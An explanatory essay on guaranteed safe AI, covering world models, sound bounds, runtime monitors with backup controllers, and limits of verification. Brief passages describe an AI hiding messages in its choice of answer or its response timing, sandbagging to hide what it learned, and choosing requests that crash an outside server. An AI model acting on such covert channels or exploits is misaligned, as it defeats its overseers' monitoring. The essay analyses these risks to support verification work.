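The energy limit doesn't predict where the mass will be at a given time, and it holds only if nothing adds energy. Friction doesn't break the limit because it removes energy, but wind added energy to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Engineers can still prove a limit if they know the maximum rate at which energy can enter. If an outside force supplies at most 0.6 watts, the energy after ten seconds is at most 8 joules and the mass is within 0.4 m of its rest position. Without damping, this limit gets weaker over time.

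### Covering every outcome that can happen

When there is no conserved quantity, engineers can calculate a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, given their uncertainty about it. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so they compute a larger one that certainly contains it. This larger set is called a sound over-approximation, and world models in guaranteed safe AI are also meant to be sound over-approximations where feasible.

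Suppose a driverless delivery car is travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) when it detects a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead. It brakes fully, but it has no measurement of how slippery the road is. Full braking takes μg off its speed every second, where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient, somewhere between 0.4 on a wet road and 0.8 on a dry one. After one second the car has travelled between 6.1 and 8.0 metres and its speed is between 2.2 and 6.1 metres a second. Its stopping distance is

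d = v²/(2μg)

which is between 6.4 and 12.8 metres. Even the longest is less than 15 metres, so the car stops in time on every road in the range, including one with wet and dry patches. Nobody has had to predict where it will stop.

A bound can be true but too loose to use. If the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, the same calculation can't show that the car will stop in time, although on a dry road the car would stop with 3.6 metres to spare. If engineers worry about ice and lower the smallest μ to 0.1, the bound on stopping distance rises to 51 metres. This bound is safer, but a car that must keep 51 metres clear ahead can't drive through a city at 36 km/h. It would have to slow to about 19 km/h to be sure of stopping within 15 metres.

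Bounds also become loose when a calculation treats one unknown as two. Omohundro illustrates this with x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The simplest interval arithmetic takes the worst case for each x separately and gives a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. The same happens with two identical cars that brake together from 10 metres a second on the same road. If the calculation gives each car its own μ, it requires a gap of 6.4 metres, in case the front car is on a dry road and the rear car on a wet one. If the friction is the same for both, they need no gap. One remedy Omohundro mentions is to split the range and calculate each part separately. With four ranges of μ, each 0.1 wide, the required gap falls to 2.6 metres.

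### Correcting errors along the way

Feedback works differently. An autopilot can hold a straight course with a very crude model because it keeps measuring how far off course it is. Suppose a crosswind that the model leaves out pushes an aircraft sideways at 10 metres a second. Without feedback the aircraft would be 36 km off course after an hour. Now let the autopilot measure the distance y from the course and steer back at a speed of Ky, with K = 0.01 per second. If w is the sideways push of the wind, the distance changes at the rate

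y′ = w − Ky

The aircraft stops drifting when Ky equals w, which happens 1 km off course. The autopilot's model of the aircraft can also be inaccurate. If the aircraft responds 20% more weakly than the model predicts, it ends up 1.25 km off course instead of 1 km. Real autopilots also add up the past error and steer harder for as long as any error remains, which brings the aircraft back on course in a steady wind.

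The roboticist Rodney Brooks turned this into a principle in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where he wrote that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so it didn't have to calculate when to grasp.

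But sensors only measure what is already there. They detect a can between a robot's fingers, but can't show what would happen if the robot drove down the stairs, so most robots also need a model. Many combine the two by re-planning, as in model predictive control, where the computer plans some seconds ahead, carries out the first fraction of a second, measures where the robot is and plans again. If a robot's real speed differs from the model's by 0.1 metres a second, it ends a one-minute plan 6 metres from the intended place. If it measures its position every second, the error grows to only about 10 cm between measurements.

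Re-planning can't reduce the horizon to zero, because each plan has to extend far enough to end somewhere safe. The delivery car has to plan at least 2.6 seconds ahead, the time it needs to stop on a wet road. An airliner over the Pacific may be three hours from the nearest runway, so its crew have to predict three hours of fuel use no matter how often they check the gauges.

Delay can make feedback useless or worse. If the autopilot's measurements arrive τ seconds late, the equation becomes

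y′(t) = w − Ky(t − τ)

and the aircraft settles down only if Kτ is less than π/2. With K = 0.01, the longest tolerable delay is 157 seconds. With measurements three minutes old, the aircraft would swing further and further from side to side, like the water temperature in a hotel shower when the guest keeps turning the tap before the last turn has taken effect. Halving K would cure the swinging but leave the aircraft 2 km off course instead of 1 km.

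Some delays are much longer than that. Cancers from asbestos usually appear twenty years or more after people breathe in the fibres, so anyone who waited to measure the harm would have let the exposure continue for decades. And some errors, such as giving a fatal dose of a medicine, can't be corrected at all.

### A monitor with a simpler backup

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended guaranteed safe AI in her 2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One design in the post combines proof with feedback. An advanced controller, which may be an AI system that nobody fully understands, runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler backup controller stands ready. Before each step, a monitor checks that the backup could still bring the machine to safety afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe.

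The delivery car's backup could be full braking. Suppose the AI keeps choosing to drive at 10 metres a second, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second, in which time the car travels one metre. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the monitor lets the car drive two more metres, because that leaves 13 metres and the car may need 12.8 to stop. Another metre would leave only 12, so the monitor brakes instead, and the car stops at least 20 cm from the pedestrian. The proof works for any AI that can't exceed 10 metres a second or override the monitor. The car would need a larger margin if the pedestrian were walking towards it, and keeping aircraft apart takes a more complicated calculation of the same kind.

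The calculation still assumes that μ is at least 0.4, so Ammann also wants the monitor to compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to more cautious behaviour if they differ. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, describes several signals a monitor could use: how far an observation is from the prediction, how much several learned models disagree, and an estimate of whether failure is still avoidable.

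This only works if the monitor detects the problem while the backup can still help. On ice, the first sign that the car's model is wrong may come when it brakes for the pedestrian, and braking is also its backup. It would be safer for the car to test its grip by braking lightly some way before the crossing. The monitor also needs its own information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so its model predicts a clear path and its planner takes it. A monitor that relied on the robot's record of obstacles would not detect the error.

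### The table-tennis robot

As evidence that a simplified model can be enough, Ammann cites a robot from Google DeepMind that learned table tennis in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber on the bat. According to Ammann, an approximation with three extra springs was good enough to beat most humans.

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that uses two joints with springs and dampers, not three springs. The team couldn't find one setting that worked for both topspin and underspin, so the simulator switched between two according to the ball's spin. The robot typically returned more than 80% of balls in simulation but fewer in reality, often because its shots landed just beyond the table. It won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players but none of the most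 advanced.

Feedback corrected some of the simulator's errors. The robot had 17 separately trained skills, such as a forehand aimed at one corner. During a match, it tracked which skills worked against that opponent and used those more often.

An inaccurate model does more harm against skilled opponents, because they look for shots that the model predicts badly. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own robot at Sony AI in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*. The standard model uses a fixed coefficient for the drag on the ball, so they used data from 277 games to work out how the coefficient varies with speed and spin. They also improved the models of the table and racket. These changes cut the median error in predicting where the ball lands by 59%, and a robot trained with the new models could compete with professionals.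 *Learning Racket-Ball Bounce Dynamics Across Diverse Rubbers for Robotic Table Tennis* (2026) found that contact models with fixed settings miss much of how the ball rebounds, especially from pimpled rubber.

Modeling the rubber as a few springs was enough for a robot to play at amateur level, which supports Ammann's point about useful abstractions. But it doesn't provide a guarantee, and Ammann concedes that the model has no certified limit on its error. A robot that misses a ball loses one point and can then adjust, while a surgical robot with an equally rough model of soft tissue might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

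### A proof about a model of the world

Ammann was replying mainly to two critics. One of them, Andrew Dickson, had written that proofs will at best cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann quotes Dickson's example of the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had proved that bugs in its onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but their proof didn't cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

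The other critic, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time listing what could go wrong and working out whether it would.

Omohundro, who supports the approach, gives an example of the gap. Programmers can prove that a program keeps a cryptographic key secret, but the proof assumes that computer memory stores what the program puts in it. In an attack called Rowhammer, an intruder repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until neighbouring cells flip from 0 to 1 or back, and can use this to extract the key even though the proof contains no mistake. Omohundro proposes modelling the electronics as well, then rewriting programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns.

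Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but answers that a model can be inexact and still be correct. The temperature limits for the bath tap were inexact but correct. The model doesn't need complete measurements of the starting state either, because it can use a range for anything nobody has measured. The braking calculation shows that this can work. But Hatfield-Dodds's question remains, which here would be how anyone knows that μ is at least 0.4.

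The two sides also argued about machines that make DNA. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that such machines should work only with a proof of safety, and Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that no one would have to prove anything about biology, only that the machine never makes a sequence outside a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board.

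Ammann offered a more ambitious answer. To guarantee that a virus can't infect a human, researchers could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. They wouldn't have to simulate a whole body. The test is deliberately overcautious, so it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

Omohundro's version is far easier to prove, because it leaves the hard question to the board, whose members could be wrong. Ammann's version needs reliable calculations of how proteins bind. It also covers only infection, but a sequence could be dangerous because it codes for a toxin.

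Hatfield-Dodds wasn't persuaded, and commented on Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems too strong. The delivery car's guarantee is conditional on enough friction, and a monitor can check whether that condition holds. But he does identify a problem with the word "guaranteed", because people may overlook the condition.

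Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates think of closed, well-understood settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but of current or near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann partly concedes this in the post, recommending the approach for areas that scientists understand well and where chaos doesn't dominate, such as managing power grids, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

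### When caution forbids everything

A sound model can also be so cautious that nobody can use it to prove any action safe. A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of an AI that writes software, some of which might contain a security hole that nobody else knows about. If the world model can't distinguish such code from safe code, a cautious verifier has to reject all of it. The commenter thought that to tell them apart, the world model would need to be nearly as capable as the AI that wrote the code. Similarly, if the delivery car's engineers allowed for a μ of zero, nobody could prove that the car would stop, however slowly it was going, so a verifier could never approve it to drive.

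Another commenter replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable under certain assumptions without modelling its users. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand a given earthquake without modelling the climate. The first commenter answered that the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything.

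Each of them is right about some specifications. Proving that "the AI never communicates outside this channel" requires a much smaller model of the world than proving that "the AI never causes harm".

Designers can sometimes avoid having to recognise harmful outputs by limiting how much information the AI can convey. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,000 solutions were acceptable, an AI could hide a message of about 10 bits in its choice among them.

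A reader extended this into a cautious model of human psychology, which assumes that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits. The reader also recognized that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that an AI could send extra bits by varying how long it takes to answer.

A machine that can't prove an action safe could ask a person instead of refusing. A loose bound would then cause delays, which are acceptable when planning a power station's maintenance for next week but not when a car has to ask at every junction.

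### Learned models with limits on their errors

In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration and called the claim that useful, sound approximations are feasible "risible". In 2026 several groups published small demonstrations with learned world models, though their guarantees are probabilistic.

Some methods use conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a limit on its next one. Researchers run the model on, say, 99 new cases and sort the errors by size. If the next case comes from the same conditions as those 99, there is at least a 90% chance that its error will be no larger than the 90th smallest. This holds for any kind of model. The computer then enlarges the reachable set at each step to allow for an error of that size.

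Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, divide the permitted risk equally between the steps of a plan, so long plans need a lot of data. To be 95% sure over 50 steps, they must be 99.9% sure at each one, which takes at least 999 measured errors. With fewer, the method gives an infinite limit, which is true but useless. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, warn that dividing the risk can make the limits too cautious. They get tighter limits by measuring the error over a whole trajectory at once.

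Nath and colleagues tested their planner on simulated robot arms that worked from camera images. In one task, the gripper had to stay below 9 cm while it moved a cube. A planner that was given the limit but didn't allow for the model's errors kept the gripper below it in 25% to 31% of runs, and one that used reachable sets did so in 94%. In another task, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle. With reachable sets, they always avoided the obstacle but completed the move in only 89% of runs. With a planner that ignored the obstacle, they always completed the move but hit the obstacle almost half the time. The researchers also moved a rope with real arms, but they used the planner without reachable sets.

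These bounds are tight enough to be useful, at least for ropes and cubes, so "risible" was too harsh. They still depend on new runs resembling the old ones, which would not be the case if a person pulled on the rope. The unlikely outcomes can also be extreme. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) explains that a conformal set can contain the outcome with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of possible outcomes.

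Another method is to write the world model as an ordinary computer program. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules of a small world, such as a queue of hospital patients, and a computer accepts the program only if it runs without breaking conditions that people declared in advance. Accepted programs predicted all 20 steps correctly in 24 of 24 trials. A language model that predicted one step at a time never did, because its errors accumulated.

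However, when a weaker language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the check, although none followed the intended rules in every case. Schwoebel and colleagues say that "verified" means only that a program satisfies the declared conditions and passes a set of tests, not that it matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds described this gap between passing a check and matching the real world.

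A world model could at least track where it lacks evidence. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes this as a research programme, with the example of a warehouse delivery robot. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified, so that the robot would have to stay in the corridor or drive slowly enough to stop for a forklift that its model doesn't include.

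## How much of the world a model must contain for a given task

A warehouse robot's model can leave out forklifts while the robot stays in a corridor that forklifts never enter. It can leave out the warehouse's electricity bill wherever the robot goes, as long as the bill is paid. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all tried to work out in general when a model can leave something out.

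### Small worlds and weak connections

The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, works out the result of each action in each state, and chooses the action with the best average result. Taken literally, this requires a person to plan the rest of their life by considering every way the universe might turn out. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and said nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead use what he called a "small world", which ignores most of the distinctions between states of the full, or "grand", world.

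For a picnic, the small world may have just two states, dry and wet. Suppose a picnic is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, lunch indoors is worth 6, and the chance of rain is 30%. The picnic is worth 7 on average, so the family goes. The 10 is itself an average, because a dry picnic is worth 12 without wasps and 4 with them, and wasps turn up on a quarter of dry days. If it is August and wasps turn up on three quarters of dry days, a dry picnic is worth only 6 on average, the value of going falls to 4.2, and the family should eat indoors.

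A small world gives the right decision if its averages match those of the grand world, but nobody can check this using the small world alone. Savage could say what makes a small world satisfactory, but he had no general rule for choosing one and suspected that the choice would always take judgement and experience.

Herbert Simon gave a physical reason why small worlds often work. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) points out that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within their parts and weak between them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every 20 minutes, while the difference between the average temperatures of two equal rooms shrinks by only 2% an hour. If one room starts at 22 °C and the other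 at 12 °C, a model that leaves out the cold room will overestimate the warm room's temperature by about 0.3 °C after three hours and 3 °C after two days. Even then, the model needs only the cold room's average temperature, because the differences between its cubicles disappear within hours.

This works when weak connections have weak effects. A fire alarm's cable carries almost no energy between rooms, but one signal along it can empty the building. Almost all connections in computer networks are like this.

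In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another form of this problem, known as the *frame problem*. A programmer who wants a machine to reason about actions in formal logic has to state both what each action changes and what it leaves alone. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take up to 100,000 statements like "painting the box doesn't move it". Logicians later found compact ways to write a default rule that nothing changes unless a listed cause changes it, but the rule doesn't make the list of causes complete. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett therefore use the name for the wider problem of how a machine could find out what is relevant without first examining everything that isn't.

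### When two states can count as one

Computer scientists have an exact test for what a model can ignore. They sort states into groups and count two states *s* and *s′* as one if, for every action *a* and every group *C*,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a)

R is the immediate reward and P is the probability that the next state is in the group. Two states in the same group must give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of moving to each group next. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces this relation, called bisimulation, to 1960 work on random processes. For a robot that handles dirty dishes, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) suggests grouping views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignoring the wallpaper.

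Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at a depot beside a canal with a drawbridge. Each minute it can wait or try to cross. Crossing works if the bridge is down, and the delivery earns one point. In any given minute, the bridge is down with probability 0.5 at low tide and 0.1 at high tide, when more ships pass. A radio in the depot plays one of ten songs. The parcel is delivered or not, the bridge is up or down, the tide is high or low, and there are ten possible songs, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 80 states.

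To find the groups, a program can start with all the states in one group and keep splitting it, a procedure that *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes:

1. Crossing earns a point only in the 20 states where the parcel is at the depot and the bridge is down, so the program separates these from the other 60.
2. When the parcel is at the depot, the chance that the bridge will be down in a minute depends on the tide, so the program splits both groups by tide. The 40 states in which the parcel has already arrived form a group of their own.
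3. The song affects neither the points nor the chance of moving between groups, so the program stops.

The 80 states have become five. The radio is gone, but the tide remains because it affects the bridge, even though no points depend directly on the tide.

If the tide can turn while the robot waits, the model must also include the time until it turns. A full tidal cycle takes about 745 minutes, so an exact model has two groups for each minute and one for delivered parcels, or 1,491 in total. If slightly more ships pass on Saturdays, so that the probability at low tide is 0.499 instead of 0.5, an exact model must also include the day of the week.

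*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the exact test "too stringent" for reasons like this and instead measures how different two states are. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Dean and Givan had already proposed merging states whose rewards and next-step probabilities differ by at most a tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 0.01, the robot's model can ignore Saturdays.

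The exact test also assumes that the robot can observe the whole state. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) explains that a system that can't has to group histories instead. A robot that can't see the water could still work out that the tide is probably high if the bridge has been up for most of the last half hour.

### What it costs to leave something out

Ignoring Saturdays makes each one-minute prediction slightly wrong. The *simulation lemma*, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced, gives an upper limit on the harm such errors can do over a whole task. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a tighter limit.

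Let *e* be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state in any one step. If the model says 0.5 and the truth is 0.49, then *e* is 1%. Lobel and Parr proved that after *t* steps the model's forecast and the truth still agree on at least (1 − e)ᵗ of the probability. The rest may be in the wrong place:

| One-step error | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
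|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | up to 9.6% | up to 63% | up to 99.99% |
| 0.1% | up to 1% | up to 9.5% | up to 63% |
| 0.01% | up to 0.1% | up to 1% | up to 9.5% |

The original lemma is about total reward. Suppose each step can earn up to one point, and each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, so that the most anyone can earn is 1/(1 − γ). If the model has the rewards right, the original limit on its error in the total is

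γe/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.999 and *e* = 1%, the most anyone can earn is 1,000 points, but this formula allows an error of 9,990 because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr's version gives 909. A system that chooses its plan using an inaccurate model can lose up to twice the error limit, since the model may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one the system picks.

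Lobel and Parr also proved that no better limit is possible, using an example in which errors have permanent effects. The real system stays forever in a state that pays a point per step. In the model, it has probability *e* at each step of moving permanently to a state that pays nothing. Many errors have only temporary effects. If the drawbridge is down 49% of the time instead of 50%, the robot waits 2.04 minutes on average instead of 2, and the next delivery isn't affected.

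The lemma can be used to calculate how broad a model must be. Suppose a cause outside the model, such as a burst water main, has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the task in any minute. Leaving it out of the model adds an error of at most 0.14% for a one-day task, but the error can reach 99.5% for a ten-year task. An error of 0.14% is acceptable only if people can accept a risk of that size. If a safety specification allows only one failure in a billion, even the one-day model has to include water mains.

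### Being right only about the decision

A model can also be wrong about what happens next and still lead to the right decision. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Planning programs estimate how good a state is by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, which adds the next reward to the average value of the states that might follow:

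v(s) ← average of [r + γv(s′)]

Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they give the same result in this calculation for a chosen set of policies (rules for acting) and a chosen set of value functions *v*. The models can differ in every other respect.

For example, suppose the robot takes a ferry that lands at the north quay on half of its trips and at the south quay on the other half, and both quays are four minutes' walk from the customer. A model in which the ferry always lands at the north quay will be wrong about the landing place half the time, but it will predict the delivery time correctly. It will also wrongly predict that the robot never passes the school beside the south quay.

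The more questions a model must answer correctly, the fewer models qualify. With five states and two actions, a model has 40 probabilities that can vary freely. Grimm and colleagues' results imply that testing five independent value functions, each with two sufficiently different policies, rules out every model except the true one. A model can therefore be very incomplete if it serves a single purpose, but it can't leave anything out if it has to be right for every purpose.

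The decision itself can require even less. Suppose the robot could also walk round by road in 5 minutes. The average wait for the bridge is 2 minutes at low tide and 10 at high tide, so the robot needs to know the tide to choose the faster route. If the road takes 15 minutes instead, waiting is better at either tide, so a model used only for this choice can leave out the tide.

Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and video games. MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves, and doesn't have to reconstruct the board. They also prove that when every available model is too simple to be fully accurate, the one that best fits the observations may not be value equivalent, even if another is.

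A model like this may be useless for checking safety, because nobody trained it to be accurate about the school. A verifier also has to check any plan the AI proposes, including plans no sensible person would think of, so its model has to be accurate for a much larger set of policies.

### What a general agent has to learn

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) assumes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. This does little to limit what the model must contain when people want to use an AI system for almost any purpose.

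In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version of this claim, but the model can be trivial, so the theorem doesn't settle how much a regulator has to model. A locked door, for instance, keeps burglars out without containing any information about burglars.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger result. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with rules that never change. The agent sees the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness. Each of its goals is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in a set order of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.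 A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probability *P* of any change in its world, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

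For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 10%, the error is at most 0.25 at depth 10, 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.024 at depth 1,000.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of two goals. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the drawbridge is down at low tide. The robot can aim to find it down on at most *k* of its next 100 visits, or on more than *k*, and its first move commits it to one or the other. A competent robot picks the likelier goal. If it picks "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 49 and "at most *k*" from *k* = 50 onward, the probability must be about 0.5.

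Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is only good at goals it must reach in the next step, its behaviour needn't reveal anything about these probabilities. Such an agent doesn't need a world model in their sense. Brooks's can-collecting robot was arguably close to being such an agent when it grasped a can.

The paper appears in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" fits the theorem better than "need", because the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes the probabilities but doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan.

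Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. They also see a safety benefit, since people could extract a model from a capable agent instead of building one themselves. But the limit on the extracted model's error is too loose to rely on for rare events. For a change with a probability of 0.001, the limit at depth 100 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, and safety often depends on events at least that rare. The method also assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it is given, and an AI that deliberately did badly could hide what it had learned.

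Two replies followed in 2026. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is good at everything. They proved that any suboptimal agent that chooses its actions based only on its goal and the current state will fail at some sufficiently deep goal. For a given task, an agent's model only needs to be accurate about the steps the task relies on. They tested this in a maze with 625 positions, using an agent that had learned from a limited number of random walks. When they put a key and a door where their method had certified the agent's model, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper where the model had failed certification, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

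This supports the idea of a task model, but the certification requires the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, for the steps it checks. The certification works in a maze or a simulator but is much harder to apply in a city.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals are still about the true states. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, the agent no longer needs to know the world behind the observations. Similarly, the safety specification "the thermometer never reads above 45 °C" requires a smaller model than "nobody gets scalded", but a system can satisfy it even when somebody gets scalded.

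### How far back the causes go

An earlier theorem comes closest to requiring that a model include everything. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent can keep making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its world, then the causes of everything that affects its success, and the causes of those causes, can be worked out from its decisions.

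*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition that to respond correctly to any change, an agent must have learned how the direct causes of success work, how their causes work, and so on. Suppose a dispatcher has to predict whether a drawbridge will be down. A tide table is normally enough. But if engineers dredge the canal so that large ships can also pass at low tide, the table will mislead a dispatcher who doesn't know that tides matter only because they change the depth of the water.

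The theorem has exceptions. An agent can miss a cause that changes how much the results vary but not their average, and an agent that is allowed small mistakes can miss weak causes. The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the world they are about, such as forecasts, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that moves objects. It also applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable. If the canal company promises never to dredge, the dispatcher no longer has to handle that change and can go back to using the tide table.

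### Can a model cover only what matters for safety?

Commenters on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues disagreed about whether a world model can be limited to the variables in the safety specification. One critic compared this to building a text predictor for only lower-case scientific papers, which the critic said would be just as hard as building one for all text. A defender offered as a counterexample the proof that a bridge will survive a given earthquake.

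The bridge proof works because its specification takes as given how hard the ground shakes. Earthquakes have many causes, but they affect the bridge mainly by moving the ground, so two worlds with the same shaking but different climates can count as one state.

Promising that the bridge will stand for a century is harder, because that promise has no "given". Engineers also need to know how often strong earthquakes happen. If they design for shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, the chance over a century is about 4%. Seismologists estimate such figures from past earthquakes and the movement of faults, without having to predict when any particular earthquake will happen. So even when causes are too complicated to model, people can sometimes measure how often they produce a certain effect. The defender similarly pointed out that anyone could be almost certain that a building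 chosen at random from anywhere on Earth has a door and a roof, even though nobody could guess its floor plan.

The next word of a scientific paper, like the floor plan, depends on the details of the subject, so a simple average won't predict it.

The critic's second objection was that engineers can already check the easy cases, so a new world model would be worth building only if it could check things that existing tools can't. The critic doubted that a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would be useful for this even if people could understand it perfectly. The defender replied that GPT-3 had broad but shallow abilities, while safety proofs mostly require depth in a narrow area. For example, people might use a detailed model of the human body to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. They could then use the model to check an AI that designs medicines,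 even if the AI knew many things that weren't in the model.

The defender also argued that a model can be much simpler than the AI it checks. Learning the rules of chess is far easier than learning to play well, and a verifier that has only the rules could in principle prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves.

These are good answers, but each depends on a boundary. In chess, only moves on the board count. A swallowed chemical does its harm inside the body, though a proof about one tablet wouldn't cover a patient who takes twenty. Advice has no such boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the harm can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. For human behaviour in general, they suggest a model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that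 checks every one. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but the check may be too strict for anything useful to pass.

### A fault in a distant server

A commenter in another discussion of proofs and AI safety gave a harder example. Programmers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But a series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown fault in an old version of the MySQL database, running on a server somewhere on the internet. To prove that this will never happen, the programmers would need to include the database's code in the proof, along with the code of every other system the program might contact.

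A model without that code lacks the information to distinguish the harmful series of requests from a harmless one. By the test for merging states, the model should keep them apart, because only the harmful one leads to a crash.

Measuring how often the fault occurs doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI can choose requests that trigger it. Earthquake records, by contrast, are useful because nobody chooses when earthquakes happen. Suppose one ordinary request in a billion triggers the fault. After a million ordinary requests, a model that leaves the fault out will be wrong by at most 0.1%. But the simulation lemma requires the error to be small for every action, and the error is 100% for the request that triggers the fault. An AI looking for faults would send that request, and an AI with no bad intentions could also find it if the crash helped with its task.

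One solution is to build a boundary. The server's owner could accept only 200 exact requests and restore the database to a clean copy after each one. Restoring the database would leave only 200 cases to test, instead of 8 million possible series of three requests. But the server would become much less useful, since nobody could store anything new in it.

Another solution is to prove that no request can break the server's database, instead of proving something about the program. Such a proof needs a model of one server but no model of the AI. Omohundro describes his aim as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. The commenter thought that nearly perfect security for a single piece of software might not be that difficult to prove. But every owner would have to prove this for their own software, including those who haven't updated it for fifteen years.

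The defender is right when everything outside the model affects safety through something that people can limit, measure or shut off, and when the AI can't get round that limit. The critic is right when an AI can choose between actions that look the same in the model but have different effects outside it. Many specifications lie somewhere in between:

| Specification | What the model has to contain |
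|---|---|
| The program never runs both motors in opposite directions | The program and the motor controls |
| The bridge survives shaking up to a given strength | The bridge and the ground under it |
| The bridge stands for a century | The same, and how often earthquakes, floods and ship collisions happen |
| The chemical is safe to swallow at a given dose | The human body, including unusual ones |
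| The program never triggers a fault in any server | The code of every server it can reach |
| The chatbot never gives harmful advice | The people who read the advice, and whatever they might do with it |

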